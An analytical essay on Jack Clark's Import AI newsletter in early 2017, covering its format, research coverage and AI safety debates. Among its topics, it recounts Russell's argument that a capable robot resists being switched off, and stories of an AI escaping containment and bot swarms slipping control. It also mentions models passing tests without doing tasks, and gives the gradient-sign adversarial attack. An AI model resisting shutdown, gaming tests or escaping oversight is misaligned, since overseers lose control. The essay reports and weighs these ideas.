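# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter, January to June 2017

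## The newsletter, its author and how an issue was put together

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about research in artificial intelligence (AI). Jack Clark, a British technology journalist, started it in the summer of 2016, and through 2017 he wrote it in his spare time while working for OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco. Most issues summarise a dozen or more papers and news stories in a few lines each, add Clark's opinion, and close with a short science fiction story. The topics vary widely; in late April 2017, for example, *Import AI Newsletter 39* covered a street camera in Shenzhen that displays the faces of jaywalkers, a method from the Chinese search company Baidu for shrinking a trained program by about 90%, and the fear that tourism and English-speaking gadgets are killing the Icelandic language.

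Clark earned a degree in English literature and creative writing in 2009, according to 字母榜's Chinese profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). He then covered data centres and supercomputers for the trade press before joining Bloomberg in 2014, where he turned to AI. He likes to say that he was the world's only neural network reporter while he was there. On 2 August 2016 he told a Bloomberg colleague that he had left because AI mattered more than anything else. A few weeks later, in Issue 4 of Import AI, he announced that he was joining OpenAI as "Strategy and Communications Director", a job he summed up as explaining AI to journalists, researchers and regulators.

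OpenAI was about a year old at the start of 2017, almost six years before it released ChatGPT. Clark described it in *Import AI* that summer as a non-profit lab for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that could do the full range of intellectual work people do. The lab published papers and free code and sold nothing to the public.

Clark later became OpenAI's policy director, then left and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, give his current title as head of public benefit. 字母榜 reports that he entered the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September 2026 with a fortune of 15.5 billion dollars. He has continued the newsletter throughout and has reached Issue 482. It now has paying subscribers, who can comment and see some essays early.

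The web address of Issue 29 of Clark's *Import AI* dates it to Monday 13 February 2017. Assuming one issue a week, Issue 23 came out on 2 January and Issue 48 on 26 June. The news in the issues fits these dates. In Issue 24, which falls on 9 January by this count, Clark wrote about sixty online games of Go that a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind had won in the preceding days. Issue 44, which falls on 29 May, covers that program's match against the champion Ke Jie, which ended on 27 May.

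### Machine learning in brief

Almost all the research Clark reported in 2017 concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Deep learning means using networks with many layers. Software sets the weights during training. It gives the network an example, such as a photograph, and the network computes an answer. The software compares this answer with a label that a person has supplied, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In Issue 4 of Import AI, Clark compared the process to liquid that rises through a stack of vessels joined by pipes and then washes back down, altering a number in each vessel on its way. Researchers afterwards try the network on examples that weren't used in training, and the share it gets wrong is its test error. All this takes an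 enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which in 2017 usually ran on GPUs, graphics chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, without labeled data. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulator, sometimes a real room) and collects a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. In Issue 36 Clark described a robot that was rewarded whenever somebody shook its hand and penalized when it tried to shake hands and nobody wanted to. It learned that looking at people and waving brought them over.

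### Inside an issue

Issue 29 has a fairly typical layout for the winter: fourteen items, then five under a heading for OpenAI, then a story. The items are in no obvious order of importance. A job advert for someone to walk beside delivery robots comes just before Ford's plan to spend a billion dollars on self-driving technology. Each item opens with a headline, often a joke, that runs straight into the text, and further points follow on lines that begin with an ellipsis. A research item normally describes what the researchers built, one result, and Clark's guess at where it might lead. Sometimes he adds an anecdote. After a paper which found that software for telling men from women by their irises was often detecting mascara, Clark retold a tale, which he called apocryphal, about a military program that learned to recognise clouds instead of Soviet tanks.

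Some items consist only of figures. The same issue gives the number of traders on one Goldman Sachs desk in New York as 600 in 2000 and 2 in 2017, with 200 computer engineers supporting the remaining two. In Issue 23 Clark gave the number of robots in Amazon's warehouses as 1,000 in 2013 and 45,000 in 2016. In Issue 26 he listed the hourly cost of an industrial robot as 5 euros, compared with 50 for a German worker and 10 for a Chinese one. Lists like these are quick to read but leave no room for caveats. The robot's hourly cost, for instance, came from Kuka, which sells robots.

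Clark worked alone and relied on his readers for help. He asked them to publish their employers' harmless data (Issue 28) and to help him get through the many papers that appear before each big machine learning conference (Issues 31 and 43). Some of them knew the field far better than he did. Jason Matheny of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sent in a list of datasets. Ian Goodfellow, a leading deep learning researcher, wrote to say that Clark had misdescribed what happens when a network stops improving, and Clark printed the correction at length in Issue 43.

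The newsletter also carried advertising. Issue 25 has a paragraph marked "Sponsored" that promotes a conference, and by June a venture capital firm, Amplify Partners, was the monthly sponsor. In March, in Issue 34, Clark had written about the conversation at an AI dinner that Amplify hosted. The June notices are clearly labelled, but a reader could hardly learn about the dinner from the label.

The newsletter's format had changed by June. In Issue 47, headlines are on their own lines, and some items list the "components used" (the software and earlier methods behind a result). References to the original papers are easier to find. From Issue 43, the story at the end also includes a note on the technologies that inspired it. Clark was also giving individual papers more space and listing their results line by line, so readers could begin to judge a claim from the newsletter alone.

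### Three items, checked

The report on eye disease in Issue 36 is a good example of the method. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale, and they often disagree. Clark explained that researchers training a network on such photographs would typically average several doctors' grades for each image and treat the average as the truth. This loses information about the individual doctors, one of whom might habitually grade a step too high while another is unusually good at spotting severe cases.

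Google's researchers trained a system to predict the grade each individual doctor would give, and then to learn how much weight each prediction should get when they are combined. The share of images placed in the wrong one of the five classes fell from 23.83% to 20.58%. That is a drop of 3.25 percentage points, or the "relative reduction of 13.6%" that Clark quoted. Clark gave both the absolute and the relative figure, which matters because the relative figure alone makes the improvement sound larger than it is. He drew the broader lesson that the variety of trained opinion on a question can itself be a useful signal. He did not say how Google decided the correct grade for the test images, which is the first thing a reader would want to know when doctors disagree.

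Issue 26 is weaker. Under the headline "Self-driving cars save lives", Clark reported that Teslas with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, crashed 40% less often than those without it, based on data Tesla had given to the US road safety regulator. The cars did not drive themselves, and the regulator counted only crashes that set off an airbag, not deaths. It found 1.3 of these crashes per million miles before the cars received Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, and 0.8 afterwards.

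Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, sued for the underlying data and in 2019 published *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, which challenged the 40% figure. Most of the cars had gaps in their mileage records. When miles driven before Autosteer were missing, crashes from that period could still be counted, which inflated the "before" rate. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. So small a subset cannot prove that the software causes crashes, but it removes the basis for the 40% figure. Clark could not have known about the gaps in January 2017, but he knew that the numbers came from the manufacturer, and his headline did not reflect this.

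Issue 30 contains a simpler error. Clark wrote that AirSim, Microsoft's free simulator for training drones, was based on the Unity game engine. According to Microsoft's release, it was based on Unreal Engine, a rival product from Epic Games. An experimental Unity version followed only in late 2018. Clark's argument was that crashing a simulated drone costs almost nothing, and that nobody yet knew how realistic a simulator had to be for the training to work on a real drone. Neither point depends on the engine. Anyone checking Microsoft's announcement could have caught the mistake, but the next issue carried no correction.

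### Reporting on the competition

Clark worked in communications at OpenAI, one of the competing laboratories he covered. To separate its news from the rest, he put it near the end, under the heading "OpenAI bits&pieces". He also wrote "we" when he meant his employer, which made clear that those items were not independent reporting.

Clark was fairly even-handed towards OpenAI's rivals. In Issue 30 he reported a ranking by a Google engineer that put DeepMind and Google's own researchers joint first, ahead of OpenAI. When he criticised competitors, he tended to give numbers that readers could check. After Google said that its custom chip was 15 to 30 times faster than graphics cards from 2015, he pointed out in Issue 39 that the advantage over Nvidia's newest cards was only between 1 and 10 times.

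But Clark rarely examined OpenAI's own work as closely as its rivals'. In Issue 38 he wrote a long item on DeepMind's simulated robot arms, noting that they relied on hand-coded information about where the blocks lay and that success fell from about 95% to about 80% without it. A week earlier OpenAI had found a single unit in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Clark called this "a surprising, mysterious result", linked to the paper and the code, and said nothing about its limits. He did warn in Issue 34 that one OpenAI technique could be costly to run, but on the whole he reviewed rivals' work and only announced OpenAI's. OpenAI's work also sometimes appeared outside its own section, as in Issue 28, where he used an OpenAI paper to test somebody else's citation finder. Nor could readers tell from the section heading which rival papers he had decided to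 leave out.

The conflict has since grown with his position. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) calls himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the agents behind it, and a translator between communities. He writes, more bluntly than he did in 2017, that he is trying to be clear about "my own culpability".

### Tech Tales

The closing story was called "Crazy&Weird" in Issue 20 and "Tech Micro Tales" in Issue 21 before it became Tech Tales. Most of the stories run to a few hundred words and open with a year and a place in square brackets, and many are addressed to "you". Clark usually took something from the previous weeks' research and imagined where it might lead. He still writes fiction for the newsletter. *Import AI 458* includes a story about a benign singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow, alongside the text of an Oxford lecture.

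The story in Issue 28 is set in an internet café in Ankara in 2023. Spambots have been learning from their conversations with people since about 2018. They argue with a stranger for a year, until the stranger trusts them enough to click on a link, and this is how they spread ideas, viruses and fraud. People get better at proving that they are human, and the bots learn from that too. The narrator hunts the people in charge of the bots but has had trouble finding any. He wonders whether some swarms have stopped taking orders, and remarks that there is an election next year. Clark builds the story on a comparison between bots and ants. A colony of bots kept off the live internet soon stops behaving like the wild ones, and its keepers learn little from it.

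The "math submarine" story in Issue 31 is gentler. In a converted church in Barcelona in 2020, a technician looks after an AI that travels along the border between proved and unproved mathematics. It returns with answers that are verifiably true but hard for a person to understand. The technician wonders whether it gets lonely, knows the question is a mistake, and keeps tending the servers. Four weeks earlier, in Issue 27, Clark had reported on a Google system that used neural networks to guide a theorem prover, so the premise had some basis in existing research. Nine years later, Clark told his readers that AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own.

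Issue 34 ends with a story set in 2025, in an Icelandic warehouse beside a geothermal power plant. A computer on a single server learns to answer lines of text, and each task it completes earns it a reward, sometimes a wider channel to the outside. It works out how to ask for more computers, and gets them. It moves on to pictures, then to finding a man in a striped jumper in ever larger images, then to a body in a three-dimensional world. The machine's training roughly follows the order Clark had suggested to researchers earlier in the issue, which was to try linking text to images before moving to full simulations. The machine cannot perceive the locks, the cameras trained on it or the small explosive charges around its enclosure. At the end, technicians are installing a supercomputer next to it, ready for the day it realises that it can break out of the simulated world.

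## Machine learning research: game-playing agents, language models and computing power

Games were the standard test for reinforcement learning in 2017, because a program can play the same game millions of times and the score serves as the reward. Most of Clark's headline results also came from games, and several of them look different when compared with the original papers.

### Go, Atari and Montezuma's Revenge

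DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Around New Year 2017, it played professionals on Asian Go websites under the name Master. Clark counted all sixty games as wins in Issue 24, then added that one was technically a draw because of a connection fault. DeepMind's October 2017 paper in *Nature*, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gives the score as 60–0, so DeepMind must have either left out the interrupted game or counted it as a win. Clark did not mention that most of the games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, which favours a computer. AlphaGo's 3–0 win in China in May, at a much slower pace, removed most of the doubt about whether it needed that advantage.

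AlphaGo combined two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, with Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional algorithm that explores likely continuations. In Issue 27 Clark expected more results from combining learned networks with hand-written algorithms. The version of AlphaGo in the October paper supported his expectation, because it learned without any human games but still used tree search.

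Issue 24 also congratulated Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on correctly predicting how far agents would advance on Atari games in 2016. The Atari benchmark (a fixed task on which researchers compare systems) is a set of several dozen old console games. Researchers put the games on a common scale as follows:

(agent's score − random player's score) ÷ (human's score − random player's score)

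A score of 100% matches the human tester's. The mean across games can mislead, because a program may score thousands of per cent on a few of them. DeepMind's UNREAL agent, from late 2016, had a mean of 880% and a median of 250%. A forecast could be right about only one of these figures, and Clark gave neither the forecast nor the result.

He was more specific about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player scores nothing until they have climbed ladders, dodged a skull and reached a key. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. DeepMind's FeUdal Networks, covered in Issue 33, deal with this by splitting the agent into two networks, a manager and a worker.

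Both networks work from a list of numbers that summarises the screen. The manager outputs a goal, which is a direction in which that list should change over roughly the next ten steps. The worker picks the joystick moves. Its reward is the game's points plus a bonus equal to the cosine of the angle between the manager's direction and the direction in which the list actually changed. The bonus is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a change at right angles and −1 for a change in the opposite direction. The manager gets no bonus. Training pushes its goals towards directions of change that were followed by more points than expected. Nobody has to define a key or a ladder, and the worker can learn from the bonus even while the score isn't changing.

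Clark gave the agent's score as about 2,600 and said he had scored between 600 and 3,200 himself, depending on his reactions. In its paper, DeepMind reported "up to" 2,600, compared with 400 for an ordinary network, which is about what a player gets for clearing the first room. Clark wrongly called the agent's score a vast improvement on previous approaches. Marc Bellemare and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had averaged more than 3,000 in 2016 by giving their agent a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen. Clark was also a beginner at the game, and the average human score that researchers later used for comparison is about 4,750.

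The approach that eventually passed that mark was closer to one Clark described in Issue 43, in which Berkeley researchers rewarded an agent for curiosity, meaning for encountering things it couldn't yet predict. He gave a good explanation of the main problem, which is that static on an untuned television is always new but never useful. The researchers avoided this by counting only changes on the screen that were relevant to the agent's own actions. Their agent learned to explore the corridors of the shooting game Doom with no other reward. In 2018 OpenAI used a related bonus to average about 8,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

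Clark's coverage was strongest when he asked how much help a program had received. In June a program from Microsoft's Maluuba lab scored 999,990 points on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, the highest score the game can display. In Issue 47 Clark rounded this up to over a million, but he pointed out that people had labelled the objects in the game and set a reward or penalty for each. He missed a similar point in Issue 31, when he covered an MIT program that beat ranked players at the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. Clark took it as evidence that reinforcement learning had moved on from 2D Atari games to complex 3D ones. However, the program read the fighters' positions from the console's memory instead of processing the 3D scene, and it reacted several times faster than a person can.

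### Environments instead of datasets

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a free package that let an agent use more than a thousand games and websites as a person would, by looking at the screen and working the keyboard and mouse. In Issue 19 Clark concluded from the effort OpenAI had put into it that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation". He argued that data had been the scarce resource while researchers were mostly training classifiers, which only map an input to a label. What an agent sees next depends on what it does, so a fixed set of examples is not enough to train it. Whoever could obtain or build many rich environments would have the advantage. As evidence, he cited work by OpenAI's competitors. Facebook and DeepMind were both preparing the strategy game StarCraft for AI research, and Microsoft was doing the same with Minecraft.

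Clark returned to the idea through the winter. In Issue 28 he asked readers how to measure agents once they had moved from Atari to such varied worlds. In Issue 30 he called simulators a strategic point of difference between companies. But in the same issue he wondered whether new datasets were a leading indicator of progress, since researchers tend to release one when they sense that a problem has become solvable. Two weeks later he took a Google dataset of formal mathematical proofs as a sign that Google thought AI was ready for theorems.

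Universe itself failed. Its games ran in real time, so agents could not practise at high speed, and delays between the agent and the game made results hard to reproduce. OpenAI replaced it with Gym Retro, a 2018 package of old console games that run much faster than normal. Andrej Karpathy, who led Universe's work on web pages, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that the project came far too early. An agent that knows nothing about language or web pages will almost never complete a booking form by chance, so it is rarely rewarded.

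Fixed datasets turned out to supply what agents lacked. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of existing text, and the model took no actions during training. For several years the leading laboratories competed over text and computing power, and environments mattered little.

Environments came back once language models were good enough to succeed at some tasks by trial and error. A typical environment is now a software project with a bug, and the model earns a reward if its fix passes the tests. In September 2025 TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments within a year. For a guide published in January 2026, the research group Epoch AI interviewed people who build and buy environments, and many worried about models that find a way to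 pass the test without doing the task. Clark was right about computation from the start and about environments roughly eight years early, but he did not foresee that an agent would first need to learn from an enormous static dataset.

### Learning from text

In Issue 48, Clark described a growing feeling among researchers that a machine would never gain common sense from studying large bodies of text, and that it had to connect words like "heavy" to a world it could act in. The two most important language results of these six months were evidence against this view, and he covered both briefly.

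In Issue 37, Clark covered OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", from April, which was found in a network that had learned to predict the next character in a sentence. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever had trained the network on 82 million Amazon reviews for a month, using four GPUs. They then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its 4,096 internal values to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier got 91.8% right, against a previous best of 90.2%, and matched older systems with a small fraction of the labelled examples. Almost all of this ability came from one of the 4,096 values. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by holding that value high or low.

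The network learned to detect opinions without being trained to do so, because this helped it predict what a reviewer would write next. The result was limited, since the network had been trained only on product reviews, which are mostly opinion, and it did less well on long documents. But the method was general. A network could first be trained to predict text, then adapted to a task using few labelled examples. In June 2018 Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues applied this method to books, using a different kind of network, and called the result GPT.

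That different network was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* on 12 June 2017. Clark covered it a week later in Issue 47; Issues 45, 46 and 48 do not mention it. His short item follows a longer one on another Google paper, about a single network that handles images, speech and translation. Clark reported that the Transformer achieved record translation results with a simpler design, and predicted that the new component would be used in larger, composite systems. He also mistakenly wrote "intention" for "attention" when describing what replaced the usual layers.

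Most earlier translation networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. The Transformer processes all the words at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. This lets it use information from a noun directly when processing a pronoun twenty words later. The comparisons can run in parallel, so they suit GPUs well. Google trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Clark left out that figure, which was the paper's best clue to what would follow, because researchers can make a network much bigger when it takes less computing to train.

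### The cost of a result

Clark did compare costs in Issue 27, in an item on another way to enlarge a network. Google's "mixture of experts" adds a layer that contains up to thousands of small networks, called experts, and a gating network that chooses which of them to use. For each word, the gate scores every expert, with some random noise added so that rarely chosen experts are sometimes used. It converts the few highest scores into weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the outputs from those experts. The rest are not run, so the network can have many parameters without using most of them on any one word. Without correction, a gate tends to keep choosing the same experts, which then improve fastest, so the researchers added a penalty for uneven use. The researchers fix the number of experts used and the gate chooses only which ones, although Clark wrote that the gate chooses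 how many.

He then compared two translation systems: Google's existing one, which took 6 days on 96 of Nvidia's K80 chips, and the mixture of experts, which took 6 days on 64. The second used 384 GPU-days, a third fewer than the first's 576. But the table in Google's paper lists the 64 chips as K40s, an older model that did more work per GPU. When the Transformer's inventors estimated how much computation competing systems used, they assumed 2.8 trillion floating-point operations a second for a K80 and 3.7 trillion for a K40. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. At those speeds, the amounts of computation for English to French are as follows.

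| System | Hardware and time | GPU-days | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's existing translator | 96 K80s, 6 days | 576 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Mixture of experts | 64 K40s, 6 days | 384 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Mixture of experts, shorter run | 64 K40s, 3 days | 192 | 0.6 × 10^20 |
| Transformer, larger version | 8 P100s, 3.5 days | 28 | 0.2 × 10^20 |

The saving Clark reported shrinks from 33% to about 12%. The shorter run, which he didn't mention, is better evidence for the method. It scored 40.35 to the existing translator's 39.22 on the usual measure of overlap with human translations, with less than half the computation. Clark joked that somebody should send Nvidia's chief executive flowers and condolences. Mixtures of experts later became common in large language models, but developers used the savings to build bigger models, and Nvidia sold more chips than ever. One such model is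 DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

Training on more GPUs loses some efficiency, because the GPUs usually split a batch of examples between them and must pool their results before the next step, which leaves some of them waiting. In Issue 29 Clark reported that Chainer, a free software package from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, ran 100 times faster on 128 GPUs than on one, an efficiency of 78% that he rightly called extremely good. By Issue 46 Facebook had trained an image classifier on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, in one hour on 256 GPUs. Clark compared this with "a week or two" on a single GPU in 2012. The famous 2012 network actually took five to six days on two GPUs, or about 11 GPU-days, and 256 GPUs running for an hour also come to about 11. The newer chips were far faster and the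 newer network needed much more computation, but training took less time mostly because Facebook used more chips at once.

The largest numerical error is in Issue 32, in an item about Google evolving an image classifier instead of designing one. The software started with a population of very simple networks. It repeatedly picked two at random, deleted the less accurate one, and added a copy of the better one with a random change, such as an extra layer. The best result classified 94.1% of the test pictures correctly. Clark wrote that this took 9 × 10^19 floating-point operations "per second" for hundreds of hours, but that number is the total for the whole run. Spread over 250 hours, or 900,000 seconds, it comes to 10^14 operations a second. The rate Clark gave is nearly a thousand times that of the world's fastest supercomputer at the time.

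The mistake affected Clark's headline, which called Google's experiment an "even bigger" global supercomputer than the one in the previous item, the company Sentient's network of borrowed machines. Sentient's network had a peak speed of 9 × 10^15 operations a second, and Google's experiment averaged about a ninetieth of that. In total, the experiment used about as much arithmetic as one of the translation systems in the table. That was a lot for sorting thumbnail pictures into ten classes, and people had already designed networks that did better. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is more than five million times as many as Google's experiment used.

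### Who owns the computers

Clark worried about who would be able to pay for computing power. In Issue 43 he quoted an academic who had spent 5,000 dollars of Google credit in a week and got four complete training runs, all for one conference paper. Google was offering researchers free use of 1,000 of its own chips, but Clark doubted that giveaways could last. In Issue 44 he showed the price of a large GPU server on Amazon's auction market jumping from 2 dollars an hour to 144 in the days before a conference deadline, and warned that the timing might be a coincidence. The peak is also weak evidence of what researchers paid, because the same server cost 14.40 dollars an hour at Amazon's ordinary fixed price, when one was available.

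Clark's general argument, in Issue 39, was that AI development needs a great deal of computing power, money and expertise, which by default favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google because they own the data centres. He expected each company to tie its machines to its own software and services, since plain computing power is hard to sell at a premium. He thought researchers would be better off with a cheap, undifferentiated supply, which they could build together, but the cloud companies had no reason to help. He asked whether researchers might come to control "the proverbial means of production", and offered two projects as possible ways to do so.

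Morpheo, funded by the French government and a Paris neurotechnology company, was meant to let people trade data and computing power and to record the transactions on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). Its developers promised a stable release for spring 2018, but it never became a general market for computing. Two of its designers, Mathieu Galtier and Camille Marini, used its ideas in Substra, software that lets hospitals and drug companies train a model together without sharing their data with one another. Golem was meant to pay people in cryptocurrency for the use of their idle computers. Clark told readers to check back in a few months for its first version, which rendered computer graphics, but it didn't arrive until April 2018, a year later. Golem still exists, but it has not produced a leading AI model.

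Training one network across home computers is difficult partly because the chips must exchange huge quantities of numbers, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the cables inside a data centre. Researchers later found ways to exchange results much less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, or about one eight-thousandth of the estimated total for Grok 4. Clark's employer, OpenAI, relied on data centres instead. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to pay for computing power, accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft, and agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud.

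## AI safety: the Asilomar principles, the dispute over risk and adversarial examples

In early 2017, AI safety (research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm) was a small field, and some of the best-known people in machine learning thought it unnecessary. Clark defended the field but covered it in only a handful of short items between January and June. He or OpenAI was involved in several of the events and papers those items describe.

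### Twenty-three principles

From 5 to 8 January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from new technology, brought more than a hundred researchers, executives, lawyers and philosophers to the Asilomar conference grounds in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 and agreed to hold back some gene-splicing experiments, and the US government soon made similar limits a condition of its research funding. The institute's *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) names Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then co-chairs of OpenAI, among the 2017 speakers.

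The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers sought a list of principles that the whole field could accept. Before the meeting they gathered opinions from published reports, condensed them into a draft, surveyed the people who were coming and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar small groups rewrote it again, sometimes producing rival versions of the same principle. Everyone present then said which versions they supported, and the organisers kept those with at least 90% support. A threshold that high favours wording that hardly anyone could object to, and the organisers had also chosen who took part in the vote.

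The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) includes "Race Avoidance", which says that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Under "Value Alignment", designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to assure people that the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values. The list doesn't specify how to test compliance with either principle or who would do it. "Capability Caution" warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but told the institute that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and so distracted from job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, read it as ordinary engineering prudence, arguing that AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers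 do.

In Issue 28, Clark gave the Asilomar conference one paragraph in the OpenAI section, under the headline "23 principles to rule them all, 23 principles to bind them". He said that he and many colleagues had attended, and that signatories would "attempt to abide by" the principles, but he didn't quote or describe any of them. A week later, in Issue 29, he added links to articles in Wired and on the blog Slate Star Codex. As an attendee, he could have reported what people at Asilomar disagreed about, which the published list doesn't show.

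The institute now calls the principles one of the most influential sets of their kind, though it is judging its own work. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, in a resolution without legal force, and 5,720 people have signed them, just under a third of them AI or robotics researchers. This support doesn't show that any company changed its plans. The principles allowed superintelligence as long as it served all of humanity. The institute has since gone much further, calling in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

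The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and its reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, and that letting a few firms decide in private what is safe is also a risk. The grades reflect poorly on voluntary race avoidance, though nobody can know how the same companies would have behaved without the principles.

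### The dispute in Issue 29

In Clark's longest discussion of risk that winter, three well-known researchers disagree. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, feared that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make the world take safety research seriously. He said he had gone through the arguments for ignoring the problem and "none of them hold water". He compared the people who made them with famous nuclear physicists who had denied that their science could lead to weapons. The comparison has a basis in history. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading a report of the speech. Eminent researchers can be badly wrong about where their own field is going, so their confidence is weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence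 of danger.

Andrew Ng, who ran AI research at Baidu, described an "evil AI hype circle" in which people exaggerate the danger, the publicity brings in research money, and the research produces more publicity. He called the spending "a massive misallocation of resources" and thought it drew attention away from a nearer problem, the loss of jobs. People who study a danger do gain when others fear it, but Baidu gained when people weren't afraid, and neither interest settles whether the danger is real. The sums were also small. In Issue 25 Clark had reported a $27 million fund for research on ethical AI, much of it for subjects unrelated to evil machines. The issue that included Ng's complaint also reported Ford's plan to spend $1 billion, 37 times as much, on one self-driving subsidiary.

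Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, said that if people are clever enough to build a superhuman machine, they probably won't be "stupid enough to give them infinite power to destroy humanity". On this view, a program has only the access that somebody gives it, and its owners can take that access away. Russell usually answers with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, so if it is capable enough, it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a will to live or any unusual power. People also hand over power gradually, because each step is useful, so no company has to decide to grant infinite power. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, describes AI systems that already write substantial pieces of the software used to train their successors.

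Clark didn't choose between the three. He worried that the subject was so "visceral" that people reacted to the frightening conclusions and never looked at the research. His examples of that research were protecting systems against adversarial examples, logical induction (a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them) and making sure that a cleaning robot doesn't wreck a home to get it tidy. Clark wrote that these were "reasonable avenues of research" that would make ordinary AI systems more dependable. This is a good reply to Ng, since the money isn't wasted if the work is useful anyway, but it doesn't address the question that divided Russell from LeCun. Clark then told readers to make up their own minds and pointed them to a reading list from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, without mentioning that Russell ran the center.

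A week later, Clark responded more briefly to Michael Shermer, the publisher of a sceptics' magazine, who thought that an AI disaster would need a long chain of coincidences. Clark gave him one sentence, headed "Skeptical about The Skeptic's skepticism", and no counterargument. Shermer's objection is serious. If a disaster requires ten independent steps, each with a one-half probability, the chance of all ten is about one in a thousand. The usual reply is that the steps aren't independent and that there may be many routes to a disaster.

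### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Often a person can't see any change. In Issue 30 Clark called adversarial examples "optical illusions for computers" and linked to a new OpenAI post on why attack may be easier than defence. He didn't say that he had written the post with five other people.

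Most attacks use the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how a network's output would respond to a small change in each number of the input. A well-known method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014, needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and J is the classifier's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇J, taken with respect to x, shows how quickly the error rises as each input number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is the distance that every number moves. The attacker increases the error by changing the picture, without altering the weights that training adjusted to reduce that error.

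A simple linear classifier shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "cat". With ε = 0.01, the attacker can shift each term by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If every shift lowers the total, it falls by 1.0, so a picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5 and is no longer classified as a cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.03. A small colour photograph contains around 150,000 numbers, so an attacker can change far more inputs than in this example. Goodfellow (2016) also pointed out in lecture slides that the weakness is not peculiar to neural networks.

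The post, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), covers two defences that had shown some promise. In adversarial training, researchers generate many adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly. In defensive distillation, they train a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, which smooths the slopes an attacker would follow. Goodfellow had helped develop the first defence and his co-author Nicolas Papernot the second, which lends weight to their conclusion that an attacker with more computing power can break both.

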